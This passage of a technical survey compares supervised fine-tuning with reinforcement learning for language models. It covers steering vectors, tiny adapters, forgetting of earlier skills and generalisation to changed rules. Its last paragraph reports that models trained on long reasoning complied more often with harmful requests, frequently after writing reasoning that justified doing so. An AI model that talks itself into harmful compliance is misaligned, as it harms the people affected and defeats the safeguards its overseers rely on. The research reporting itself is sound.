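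Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, used a different small adapter to test the idea that the model already has the needed skills. They froze all the model's weights and added a trained list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal values after every layer. Each layer's vector is the same for every token and question. For Llama-3.1-8B, this amounts to about 131,000 trained numbers, many more than TinyLoRA but far fewer than the 3 million of rank-1 LoRA.

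The vectors were trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward given when the correct answer appeared in a box. The table gives accuracy, averaged over eight answers per question, for models trained and tested on the same type of problem. The LoRA adapters had rank 4.

| Problems | Model | Untrained | Full fine-tuning | Steering vectors | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
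| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 74.2 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 85.4 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 69.4 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 | 24.3 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 50.4 |

Steering vectors came within 7 points of full fine-tuning in every case. They did better in one case, perhaps because the settings for full fine-tuning were poorly chosen. Sinii and colleagues tried only a narrow range of settings.

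The untrained scores are again a poor measure of ability. Qwen2.5-1.5B starts at 0.6 per cent on GSM8K here, but Zeng and colleagues measured 55.7 per cent for the same model with a simpler prompt and greedy decoding. The gain from steering is 73 points here, but would be about 18 points if measured from 55.7 per cent. Most of the gain could therefore come from putting answers in the required form and choosing tokens less randomly.

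Sinii and colleagues interpreted each vector by finding the tokens whose output directions it most resembled. In the Llama Instruct model, a vector in an early layer matched programming terms and names, one in the middle matched words such as "correctness" and "precision", and one near the end matched "because", "therefore" and "however". This suggests that the vectors make careful, connected explanations more likely. The interpretation is tentative because later layers can transform what a vector adds, and because another language model sorted the top tokens into themes.

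Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies skills the model already has. They openly assume that a steering vector can only strengthen existing features. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of how such vectors work, describes this as the common view. The experiment can't test that assumption, but it does show that making the same adjustment to the model for every problem is enough to produce most of the gain. That adjustment can't contain the solutions to thousands of different problems, so the frozen model must still do the calculations.

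### A guarantee against overfitting

Small adapters also make it possible to prove that a model hasn't just fitted its training problems. With 13 numbers of 16 bits, training can choose between at most $2^{208}$ adapters. When there are few possible choices, it is unlikely that any of them does much better on the training problems than on new ones by luck. A standard bound says that, with 95 per cent confidence, accuracy on new problems of the same kind is lower by at most

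$$\sqrt{\frac{208\ln 2 + \ln 20}{2 \times 7{,}500}} \approx 0.10,$$

or 10 percentage points, for 7,500 training problems. The same formula gives nothing useful for millions of parameters, because the limit exceeds 100 points. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA for this reason. The guarantee assumes that the model didn't already see the problems in pretraining.

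### Training inside the principal directions

TinyLoRA changes each matrix only within its two strongest singular directions. Zhu and colleagues had argued that reinforcement learning avoids these principal directions, and Yin and colleagues had argued that the PiSSA adapter collapsed because it starts in them. If TinyLoRA works, reinforcement learning can make useful changes in the principal directions, even if it tends to make changes outside them when every weight is trainable.

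The two findings may have the same cause. Changes along a principal direction have a strong effect on the outputs. Training that can adjust only 13 numbers needs a strong effect from each, while training that can adjust billions of weights can reach the same result through many smaller effects. PiSSA trains many more parameters in these directions, so its updates could more easily become too large. Building TinyLoRA from randomly chosen or weak directions, with the learning rate tuned for each, would show whether the principal ones are better.

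### Changing how a robot moves

Morris and colleagues tested only maths and caution that their results may not apply to subjects such as science or creative writing. Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, applied TinyLoRA to a 7-billion-weight model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The model could already do the tasks, and they trained it to carry objects higher without failing more often.

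With 256 trained numbers, GRPO raised the carrying height by 85 and 44 millimetres on the two training tasks, with 93 per cent success. The arm also carried the object 54 millimetres higher on a task it hadn't trained on. An evolutionary search, which scores many adapters and moves towards the best ones, raised the height by 120 and 135 millimetres on the training tasks. Training only eight numbers changed the height by about 5 millimetres. Adding the word "high" to the instruction had almost no effect, so the adapter did more than a short prompt could.

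This fits the idea that a few numbers can change the style of an existing skill, but the training also damaged other skills. On eight tasks outside the training set, success fell from 96 per cent to 54 per cent after GRPO and to 24 per cent after the evolutionary search. When Tcheng and Zhu scaled the GRPO adapter down to 60 per cent of its trained size, success recovered to 93 per cent and about half of the extra height remained. Training very few parameters therefore doesn't by itself protect a model's other abilities, since even 256 numbers can change its outputs a lot.

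## Why reinforcement learning forgets less of what the model knew

The robot arm lost skills it already had, although training adjusted only 256 numbers. Language models can also lose earlier abilities when trained on a new task, and several groups have found that SFT causes more of this forgetting than reinforcement learning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far training moves the model's outputs. They argue that a model training on its own answers tends to find a solution close to its starting behaviour, while SFT can pull it towards a distant one.

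### Plotting old skills against new ones

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For reinforcement learning on the language models, they used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. For SFT, the maths solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 and the chemistry solutions from GPT-4o, and the researchers kept only those with the correct result. They measured forgetting in the language models on six unrelated tests, including general knowledge, instruction following and programming. For the robot model, they measured it on opening and closing drawers.

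Comparing a single pair of runs could mislead, because a method that learns nothing also forgets nothing. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted each one's old-task score against its new-task score. For each method, they drew a curve through the models with the best trade-offs. As the new-task score rose, the curve for reinforcement learning stayed almost flat, while the curve for SFT fell, most sharply in maths, where even small gains came with large losses. On chemistry, SFT showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

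### What predicts forgetting

The group then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting under either method. The best was the KL divergence $\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, averaged over questions from the new task, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the trained one. In a small image classifier, a curve fitted to this divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). The $R^2$ was lower for the language models, at 0.71, which the researchers attributed to noise in their estimates.

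The classifier first learned to label digits and items of clothing, and then trained further on digits alone. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd digit, so a picture of a 4 had five correct labels. In SFT, the classifier learned to copy an arbitrary choice among them, such as 0 for every even digit, while in reinforcement learning it could settle on any correct label. The table shows how well other measurements predicted forgetting, defined as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

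| Measurement | $R^2$ in the image classifier |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, $\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ | 0.93 |
| Total variation (another distance between outputs) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

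Sparsity and rank did not predict forgetting, since every method changed the weights densely and at full rank when training ran in fp32. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) also tracked several measures of weight change while fine-tuning language models. None of these measures distinguished the runs that forgot catastrophically from the ones that didn't.

### Three answers, two of them correct

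Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and both B and C are correct. If training removes A and keeps the proportions of the others, B gets 0.75 and C gets 0.25. The divergence from the start is

$$0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.3} + 0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.1} = \ln 2.5 \approx 0.92.$$

No other always-correct model has a lower value. A model that copies only a demonstration of C has a value of $\ln(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$, and one that copies only B has a value of 1.20. All three models are equally accurate, so they earn the same reward.

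These values are for $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. The opposite direction, $\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, predicted forgetting best, but it is infinite here because the probability of A has fallen to zero. If each wrong or abandoned answer instead keeps a probability of 1 per cent, $\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ is 2.09 for filtering and 3.25 for copying C, so filtering still gives the smaller divergence.

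Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version. Let $\Pi$ be the set of models that training can reach and $P^*$ the set of models that are always correct. Under their assumptions, policy gradient training converges to

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^*\cap\,\Pi} \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

the always-correct model closest to the start. The proof assumes a finite set of answers, a reward of 0 or 1, and at least one reachable model that is always correct. It also requires $\Pi$ to be an exponential family, a class of distributions with a simple geometry. As the researchers acknowledge, neural networks generally don't form such a family.

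The proof also assumes that each update fits the current model's correct answers completely or almost completely. Real training takes small steps, which changes the result even with three answers. If each answer has its own score, the expected policy gradient on that score is the answer's probability times its reward minus the average reward, or probability × (reward − average reward). The average reward is 0.4, so the gradient is 0.18 for B, 0.06 for C and −0.24 for A. B's score rises three times as fast as C's, which widens its lead. By the time A has fallen to 1 per cent, B has about 95 per cent and C about 4. The divergence is then 1.02, compared with 0.86 for a model that also leaves 1 per cent on A but keeps B three times as likely as C. In this example, reinforcement learning ends up near the closest solution but does not reach it.

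### SFT with a better target

If forgetting depends on the distance from the starting model and not on the training method, SFT should forget little when its examples lead to a nearby solution. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in the image classifier. For each picture, they calculated the correct label distribution closest to the starting model's, drew labels from it and ran ordinary SFT. This gave a better trade-off between learning the new task and retaining the old one than reinforcement learning did. SFT on labels from a classifier trained with reinforcement learning matched that classifier on both tasks.

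They also trained on the chemistry questions in four ways to separate the effect of on-policy data, meaning the model's own answers, from the effect of penalizing wrong answers. GRPO used the model's own answers, both right and wrong. A simpler policy gradient used only the correct ones, which amounts to SFT on freshly sampled answers. Ordinary SFT used answers from an outside source, and SimPO used both correct and incorrect outside answers. The two on-policy methods had similar trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old skills, while SimPO behaved like SFT. Learning from wrong answers therefore didn't explain why the on-policy methods protected old skills.

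A KL penalty is a more direct way to keep SFT close to the starting model. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that, with suitable settings, adding one greatly reduced forgetting while the model still learned the new task.

### Forward and reverse KL

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They trained the model on one task, then tested it on the other two, as well as on maths and safety. Llama-3.3-70B generated the answers used for SFT. The table shows the change on the trained task, followed by the average change on the other tests, in percentage points.

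| Model | New task | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | IFEval | +25.2 / −27.8 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | +11.1 / −38.5 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval | +24.2 / −5.6 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MMLU | +9.4 / −14.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Countdown | +10.4 / −29.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

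The Countdown results are hard to interpret because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, the released SFT examples contain no reasoning. The model may simply have learned to answer without reasoning.

Chen and colleagues found these results puzzling at first, because reinforcement learning might be expected to abandon old skills more readily than SFT. Let $\pi^*$ be the ideal model for the task. SFT minimises the forward divergence $\text{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, which is large when the model gives low probability to outputs the ideal model would produce, so it pushes the model to cover everything in the examples. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is large when the model produces outputs the ideal model wouldn't. A model can keep the reverse divergence low by covering one part of the ideal distribution and ignoring the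 rest.

A simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests why reinforcement learning forgets less. It compared forward KL, the objective that corresponds to supervised fine-tuning, with reverse KL, which corresponds to reinforcement learning. The old knowledge was a bell curve around −3 and the new task a bell curve around 3.5. A model made of a single curve had to leave the old position to reach the new one. By the time its overlap with the new task had risen by 0.9 (on a scale from 0 to 1), its overlap with the old knowledge had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. A model made of two curves could leave one in place and move the other. Training with reverse KL did this and left the old curve largely intact, while forward KL shifted probability away from it and reduced the overlap by 0.12. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like the two-curve model because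 it has many separate skills.

Like many of the experiments on sparsity, the simulation compares methods at different learning rates. In the two-curve case, forward KL forgot at a learning rate of 0.15, while reverse KL ran at 0.01. At 0.01, forward KL failed to learn the new task in the time allowed, and the researchers tried no rate in between. Equating reinforcement learning with reverse KL also depends on the KL penalty, but GRPO had a similar trade-off without it in every case except Llama models trained on IFEval.

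In theoretical comparisons, part of reinforcement learning's advantage can also come from the assumptions. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that reverse KL preserves old behaviour, but it gives reinforcement learning a target that includes that behaviour and SFT a target that contains only the new task. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the SFT examples come from the old task, the best SFT solution assigns a share $\lambda$ of its probability to that task.

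### How fresh the model's own answers must be

Chen and colleagues also tested whether GRPO's advantage estimates protect old skills. REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method without them, learned less than GRPO but usually forgot a similarly small amount. They then ran SFT on the model's own correct answers, sampling new ones at the start of every pass through the questions. This roughly matched or exceeded ordinary SFT's accuracy on the new task with little or no forgetting, so limiting forgetting doesn't require answers from the latest version of the model.

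Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with all the answers sampled before training, did much worse. Llama-3.2-1B trained this way on MMLU lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost after SFT on the larger model's answers. This is hard to reconcile with the success of the ideal target in the image classifier. That target, which gives B and C probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, is exactly the distribution of the starting model's correct answers, so training on samples from it should cause little forgetting.

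One possible reason is that the language model trained twice on at most five answers per question. A few samples don't represent the whole distribution, and repeated training on them can make the model assign far too much probability to their particular wording. Even though training started with familiar answers, the divergence from the starting model reached 39.3 in this run, compared with 4.1 for GRPO.

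These experiments also cast doubt on KL divergence as a universal predictor of forgetting. Across all models, tasks and methods, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52 (a straight-line $R^2$ of about 0.27). Rejection-sampling fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-1.5B on IFEval gave a divergence of 25.0 and a loss of 3.0 points on other tasks. Training on MMLU gave a divergence of only 3.0 but a loss of 14.0 points. The estimates used just 100 questions each, but noise alone is unlikely to reverse the order so strongly. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a study of Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, also reports that the divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting, and that reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits than SFT but learned the new task more slowly.

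### The same experiments with smaller steps

Joshi and colleagues present the most serious challenge to the on-policy explanation. They repeated four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons and added SFT runs with lower learning rates and smaller batches. The original settings in the table are a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.00005 for the 8B model and 0.0001 for the 1B model. The added runs used learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.00002 and batch sizes of 16 or 32. Each entry again gives the change on the new task, then the change elsewhere.

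| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Most of the forgetting disappeared, even though the SFT answers still came from another model. In the first row, SFT matched GRPO on the new task and retained slightly more of the old ones. GRPO still forgot less than SFT with the smaller model. The comparison also favors SFT, because Joshi and colleagues adjusted its settings to reduce forgetting but ran GRPO with only one configuration.

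Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate and found that the model no longer learned enough. But they tested this with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and their usual batches for IFEval and MMLU held 128 examples. A batch of 16 gives eight times as many steps for the same data, which can make up for the smaller steps. Their paper lists a learning rate of 0.000005 for the 8B model, but according to Joshi and colleagues, the released SFT script used ten times that.

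A difference in learning rates can't so easily explain the result in *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues tried SFT at rates from 0.00001 to 0.00009, with batch sizes as small as 16, and GRPO at rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005. They still found a steep trade-off on chemistry. Joshi and colleagues used SFT to raise Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on questions from the same chemistry collection from 33.9 to 68.6 per cent, and the model lost only 1.4 points across nine kinds of earlier ability. Joshi's group also had trouble reproducing the amount of forgetting that Shenfeld's group had reported in a later paper, and don't know why. Different demonstrations or evaluation details may be responsible.

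Training on the model's own answers kept an advantage on one task even after careful tuning. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation, in which the model writes an answer and a copy of the model that has seen the demonstration gives feedback on every token. When they allowed at most 3 points of forgetting, SFT gained 7.3 points on American bar exam questions and self-distillation gained 18.5. The two methods were about equal on chemistry and tool use.

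Some outside answers are also less like the model's own output than others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on demonstrations from Qwen3-32B made Gemma-3-12B forget much more broadly than Qwen3-14B-Base, which belongs to the same family as the teacher. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) links forgetting to tokens in such data where the model confidently predicts something else. Forgetting fell sharply when training ignored tokens in the lowest 15 per cent for both probability and uncertainty. As with sparsity, unlikely tokens and large update steps may act together to cause forgetting, and reducing either helps.

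A model may also keep much of its knowledge after it stops producing usable answers. At the highest learning rates, Joshi and colleagues found losses of 20 to 49 points on tests that require a written response, such as programming or instruction following, but only 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests.

### Whether small adapters protect old skills

LoRA had a reputation for reducing forgetting before anyone compared it with reinforcement learning in this respect. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and also forgot less. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that, with Llama-2-7B, adapters of rank 16 and 64 fell short on the new task, and rank 256 caught up only on question-and-answer data. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth and colleagues also found less forgetting with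 LoRA. They linked the forgetting that remained to strong new singular directions that LoRA added to the weight matrices.

But a model can also forget less because it learned less. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B with SFT at many learning rates and compared how much the models learned and forgot. At the learning rate that was best for the new task, LoRA models forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones, as in the earlier work. Across all rates, however, every LoRA model had a fully fine-tuned counterpart that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, provided full fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pretraining. In GPT-2, higher LoRA ranks generally gave better trade-offs than lower ones. Models trained with SGD forgot much more than those trained with AdamW for the same amount learned, although SGD changes very few weights in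 reinforcement learning.

With other settings fixed, a larger adapter can still cause more forgetting. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reports raising the rank from 64 to 256 for Qwen3-14B. In one of its two training procedures, the drop in score grew from 3.3 to 7.3 points on difficult science questions and from 2.0 to 7.0 on MMLU-Pro. This is compatible with the result from Liu and colleagues, who compared models after equal learning. It fits the idea that a small adapter reduces forgetting by limiting how far the outputs move, which a lower learning rate can also do. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that both measures keep the KL divergence small in SFT.

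LoRA can greatly reduce forgetting when a model learns several tasks in turn. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT, a language model from 2018, lost 19.9 per cent on earlier tasks with full fine-tuning and only 0.6 per cent with LoRA. But its final average accuracy was lower with LoRA, at 59.5 per cent compared with 64.5 per cent, so the adapter again learned less.

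None of these experiments varies adapter size under both SFT and reinforcement learning. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) comes closest, with robot models that learn a series of tasks. Reinforcement learning with LoRA on a large pretrained model caused little forgetting. Forgetting increased when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with SFT, when they removed LoRA, and when they used a network of only 12 million weights. On-policy training by itself was therefore not enough to keep forgetting low in this setting. Because the experiment changed one component at a time, it does not show whether LoRA would have reduced forgetting just as much under SFT.

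### When reinforcement learning forgets

Reinforcement learning can also damage old skills, particularly when it runs for a long time without anything to keep the model close to its starting state. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Reasoning Gains* that openly available reasoning models had become worse at perceiving images and at staying faithful to the information given. To counter this, they mix general tasks back in and adjust the weight of each goal during training.

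How much a model forgets also depends on the new task. In Chen and colleagues' table, the 8B Llama model lost 3.4 points on other tasks when trained on IFEval with GRPO, and 7.7 with REINFORCE. In their simulation, training with reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when they moved the new task further from anything the model already did. The three-answer example shows why. If the correct answers start with a total probability of $p$, even the closest model that is always correct has a divergence of $\ln(1/p)$ from the starting model. That is 0.92 when $p$ is 0.4, but 6.9 when $p$ is 0.001.

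In on-policy training with a teacher, the teacher may also pull the model away from its own correct answers. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) derives how much extra divergence a mismatched teacher causes in self-distillation. It predicts forgetting from this divergence by assuming the relationship between KL and forgetting found in *RL's Razor*, but that relationship held only loosely in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

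A model can even forget parts of the task it is practising. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) tracks individual problems through an RLVR run and finds that the model stops being able to solve some it had solved earlier. Average accuracy hides these losses as long as the model learns to solve new problems faster than it forgets old ones. The paper proposes retesting the model on solved problems from time to time and putting any it now gets wrong back into the training queue.

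## Whether reinforcement learning generalises better to changed tasks

A model that keeps its old abilities may still learn a new task too narrowly to perform well when the task changes. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) tested this by training models under one rule and scoring them under another. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rule, and SFT made it worse. The paper's title became a common summary of how the methods differ, but later studies found that SFT can do about as well with better data or longer training.

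### A card game and a walk through New York

In the card game, the model sees four playing cards and must combine their values to make 24, using each card once. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of these face cards. Each prompt includes the current rule.

With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, the model can make 24 as 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 if the king counts as 10. If the king counts as 13, the model needs another solution, such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3. It then has to follow the stated rule and calculate with numbers that never appeared in training.

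In the navigation task, the model follows written directions past landmarks on New York streets. It learns to turn by compass direction ("north", "southwest"), then is tested on turning relative to the way it is facing ("left", "slightly right"). Both tasks have a text version and a picture version.

Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT, then continued training the resulting model with either more SFT on expert answers or PPO, using about the same amount of compute for each. In the card game, the model received feedback from a checker when an answer was wrong and could make up to five attempts. A hand counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The table gives percentages under the changed rule.

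| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, hands solved | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as pictures, hands solved | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation by text, correct steps | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation by pictures, correct steps | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

"SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes" plots the scores under the trained rule but does not list them. When the cards were shown as pictures, SFT did worse than reinforcement learning even under that rule, and no SFT run scored above 30 per cent at any learning rate tried. The drop from 11.2 to 5.6 is therefore weak evidence of narrow learning, since SFT had not learned the original task well either.

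The navigation result is the most striking, but it counts single steps. In the picture version, neither method completed more than 1 per cent of whole routes. The gains from reinforcement learning on cards were small and depended on the number of attempts. In a separate test on the text version, performance under the new rule improved by 6.0 points with ten attempts but only 0.5 with one.

Chu and colleagues also changed what the model saw while keeping the rules the same. When models trained on black cards were tested on red ones, reinforcement learning raised the score from 23.6 to 41.2 per cent, while SFT lowered it from 23.6 to 13.7. When models trained in New York were tested on navigation in nine cities around the world, reinforcement learning raised the score from 16.7 to 77.8 per cent, while SFT lowered it from 16.7 to 11.1. The navigation test has 18 routes, so reinforcement learning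 raised the number completed from 3 to 14, and SFT lowered it by one, to 2.

### Two senses of "memorise"

Chu and colleagues define memorisation in a footnote as the ability to produce near-exact copies of training examples, but their experiments measure how much accuracy falls when a rule changes.

In the debate over whether SFT memorises, "memorise" nearly always means failing when the task changes, which is different from storing training text that someone could recover word for word. A model that always counts a king as 10 has learned a general rule that it can apply to hands it has never seen, but the rule is wrong for a test that counts a king as 13. Another model might be able to recite its training solutions and still adapt when the prompt changes the king's value to 13.

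### Why the reinforcement learning runs began with SFT

Reinforcement learning did not work without the first SFT stage. When Chu and colleagues applied it directly to the Llama model in the card game, the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checker could not extract an answer, and none of the runs improved. DeepSeek's R1-Zero succeeded without SFT, a difference they attribute to the starting model.

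Too much SFT also caused problems. Reinforcement learning could not restore the accuracy of a navigation model that scored below 1 per cent under the new rule, because the model kept using the old directions. The comparison is therefore between two ways of continuing training after a moderate amount of SFT.

The training data also differed. SFT used single correct answers, while reinforcement learning included the checker's messages and further attempts. To address this, Chu and colleagues ran SFT on examples that included mistakes and the checker's messages. Accuracy under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that SFT itself was responsible. But these examples kept the same fixed rule and contained no worked reasoning, and those two features turned out to be what mattered.

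### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) suspected that SFT models ignored the rule because it was the same in every training example. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In one changed version of Sokoban, the model had to answer 1, 2, 3 or 4 instead of up, down, left or right.

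After ordinary SFT, Qwen solved 98 per cent of the original puzzles and Llama 92 per cent, but neither solved any with the numbered moves. Lin and colleagues then tested the same models with a prompt that asked for numbers and a scorer that accepted only the old words. Qwen scored 93 per cent and Llama 90 per cent, so they could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the new instructions.

The remedy was to give each training example four random words for the moves and explain those words in the prompt. When the moves were numbered, this raised the accuracy of supervised fine-tuning from 0 to 89 per cent for Qwen and 91 per cent for Llama. Reinforcement learning reached 69 per cent for Qwen and 28 per cent for Llama.

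For the card game, Lin and colleagues varied the values of the face cards during training and, separately, added worked reasoning to the SFT examples. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO after ten steps of SFT on worked reasoning. The table shows the percentage of hands solved.

| Model | Training | Face cards 10 (trained rule) | Face cards 7 | Face cards 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
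| Qwen | SFT, answers only | 61 | 25 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen | SFT, varied rules | 78 | 70 | 7 | 1 |
| Qwen | SFT, reasoning | 95 | 90 | 86 | 26 |
| Qwen | SFT, both | 96 | 93 | 89 | 29 |
| Qwen | Reinforcement learning | 93 | 87 | 80 | 22 |
| Llama | SFT, answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama | SFT, varied rules | 82 | 72 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama | SFT, reasoning | 96 | 93 | 86 | 18 |
| Llama | SFT, both | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 |
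| Llama | Reinforcement learning | 92 | 83 | 76 | 37 |

Lin and colleagues attribute most of the apparent memorisation to fixed prompts, but their table only partly supports this. Training on varied rules helped a great deal when the test rule counted face cards as 7, a number the model already knew from other cards. It did almost nothing when face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, as in Chu and colleagues' test. Training on worked reasoning improved results on that test, even when the model saw only one rule in training. A model that writes out its calculation can try combinations and check them, whereas one trained only on answers has to produce a correct formula straight away.

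When arbitrary symbols stood for the moves in Sokoban, SFT with reasoning alone solved 22 per cent of puzzles with Qwen and 21 per cent with Llama. Adding varied prompts raised this to 100 and 99 per cent. Combining reasoning with varied prompts also worked best on the hardest puzzles, which had two boxes on a larger grid. SFT with both solved 40 per cent of these with Qwen and 30 per cent with Llama, compared with 10 and 2 per cent for reinforcement learning.

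The reinforcement learning results for Llama in Sokoban are a poor benchmark, since that model solved only 43 per cent of the puzzles it had trained on. Lin and colleagues chose the best saved version of each model by its average over these same tests, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic. Their results show that the SFT loss does not prevent a model from coping with new rules. But the worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning, so the results don't show that one can get equally good examples without it.

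### Training length, solution quality and model size

Huan and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test than changing a rule in a game. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, they trained models on maths and tested whether the models improved at programming or science. According to Lin and colleagues' summary, models trained with reinforcement learning improved in other areas too, while SFT models often got worse at tasks that did not involve reasoning.

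Ren, Wang and colleagues (*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, 2026) suspected that such SFT runs had stopped too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 maths problems with long worked solutions that the larger Qwen3-32B had written and an automatic check had confirmed. After one pass through the data, they too found large gains in maths and small or negative changes elsewhere.

They then extended training to eight passes. Scores on several other tests fell at first, recovered, and ended above those of the starting model. The answers became much longer as scores fell and shorter again as they recovered. The model seems at first to copy the length of the examples and make unproductive attempts, and only later to learn how to use the extra reasoning.

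The kind of solution mattered as much as the length of training. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B-Base after eight passes through different data sets, each with about 20,000 examples.

| Training data | MATH500 | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Maths with long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
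| The same solutions without the exploratory part | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Short human-written maths solutions | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown puzzles with long reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Training on the human-written solutions, which often skip steps, lowered every score here, including maths. A researcher who used only this data set could easily conclude that SFT doesn't generalise. But training on Countdown, which contains only simple arithmetic, improved science and programming scores. The puzzles teach no science, so the model probably carried over the habit of trying an approach, checking it and going back.

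With the same maths data, the 4- and 8-billion-weight models made smaller gains than the 14-billion-weight model. The 1.7-billion-weight model improved little or got worse on every test and kept writing long answers.

Training on long reasoning also had an unwelcome effect beyond the training tasks. The models complied with more harmful requests, often after generating reasoning that justified doing so. Ren and colleagues found such justifications in 67 per cent of responses to harmful requests, compared with 31 per cent after training on the same solutions without the exploratory part and 6 per cent before training.

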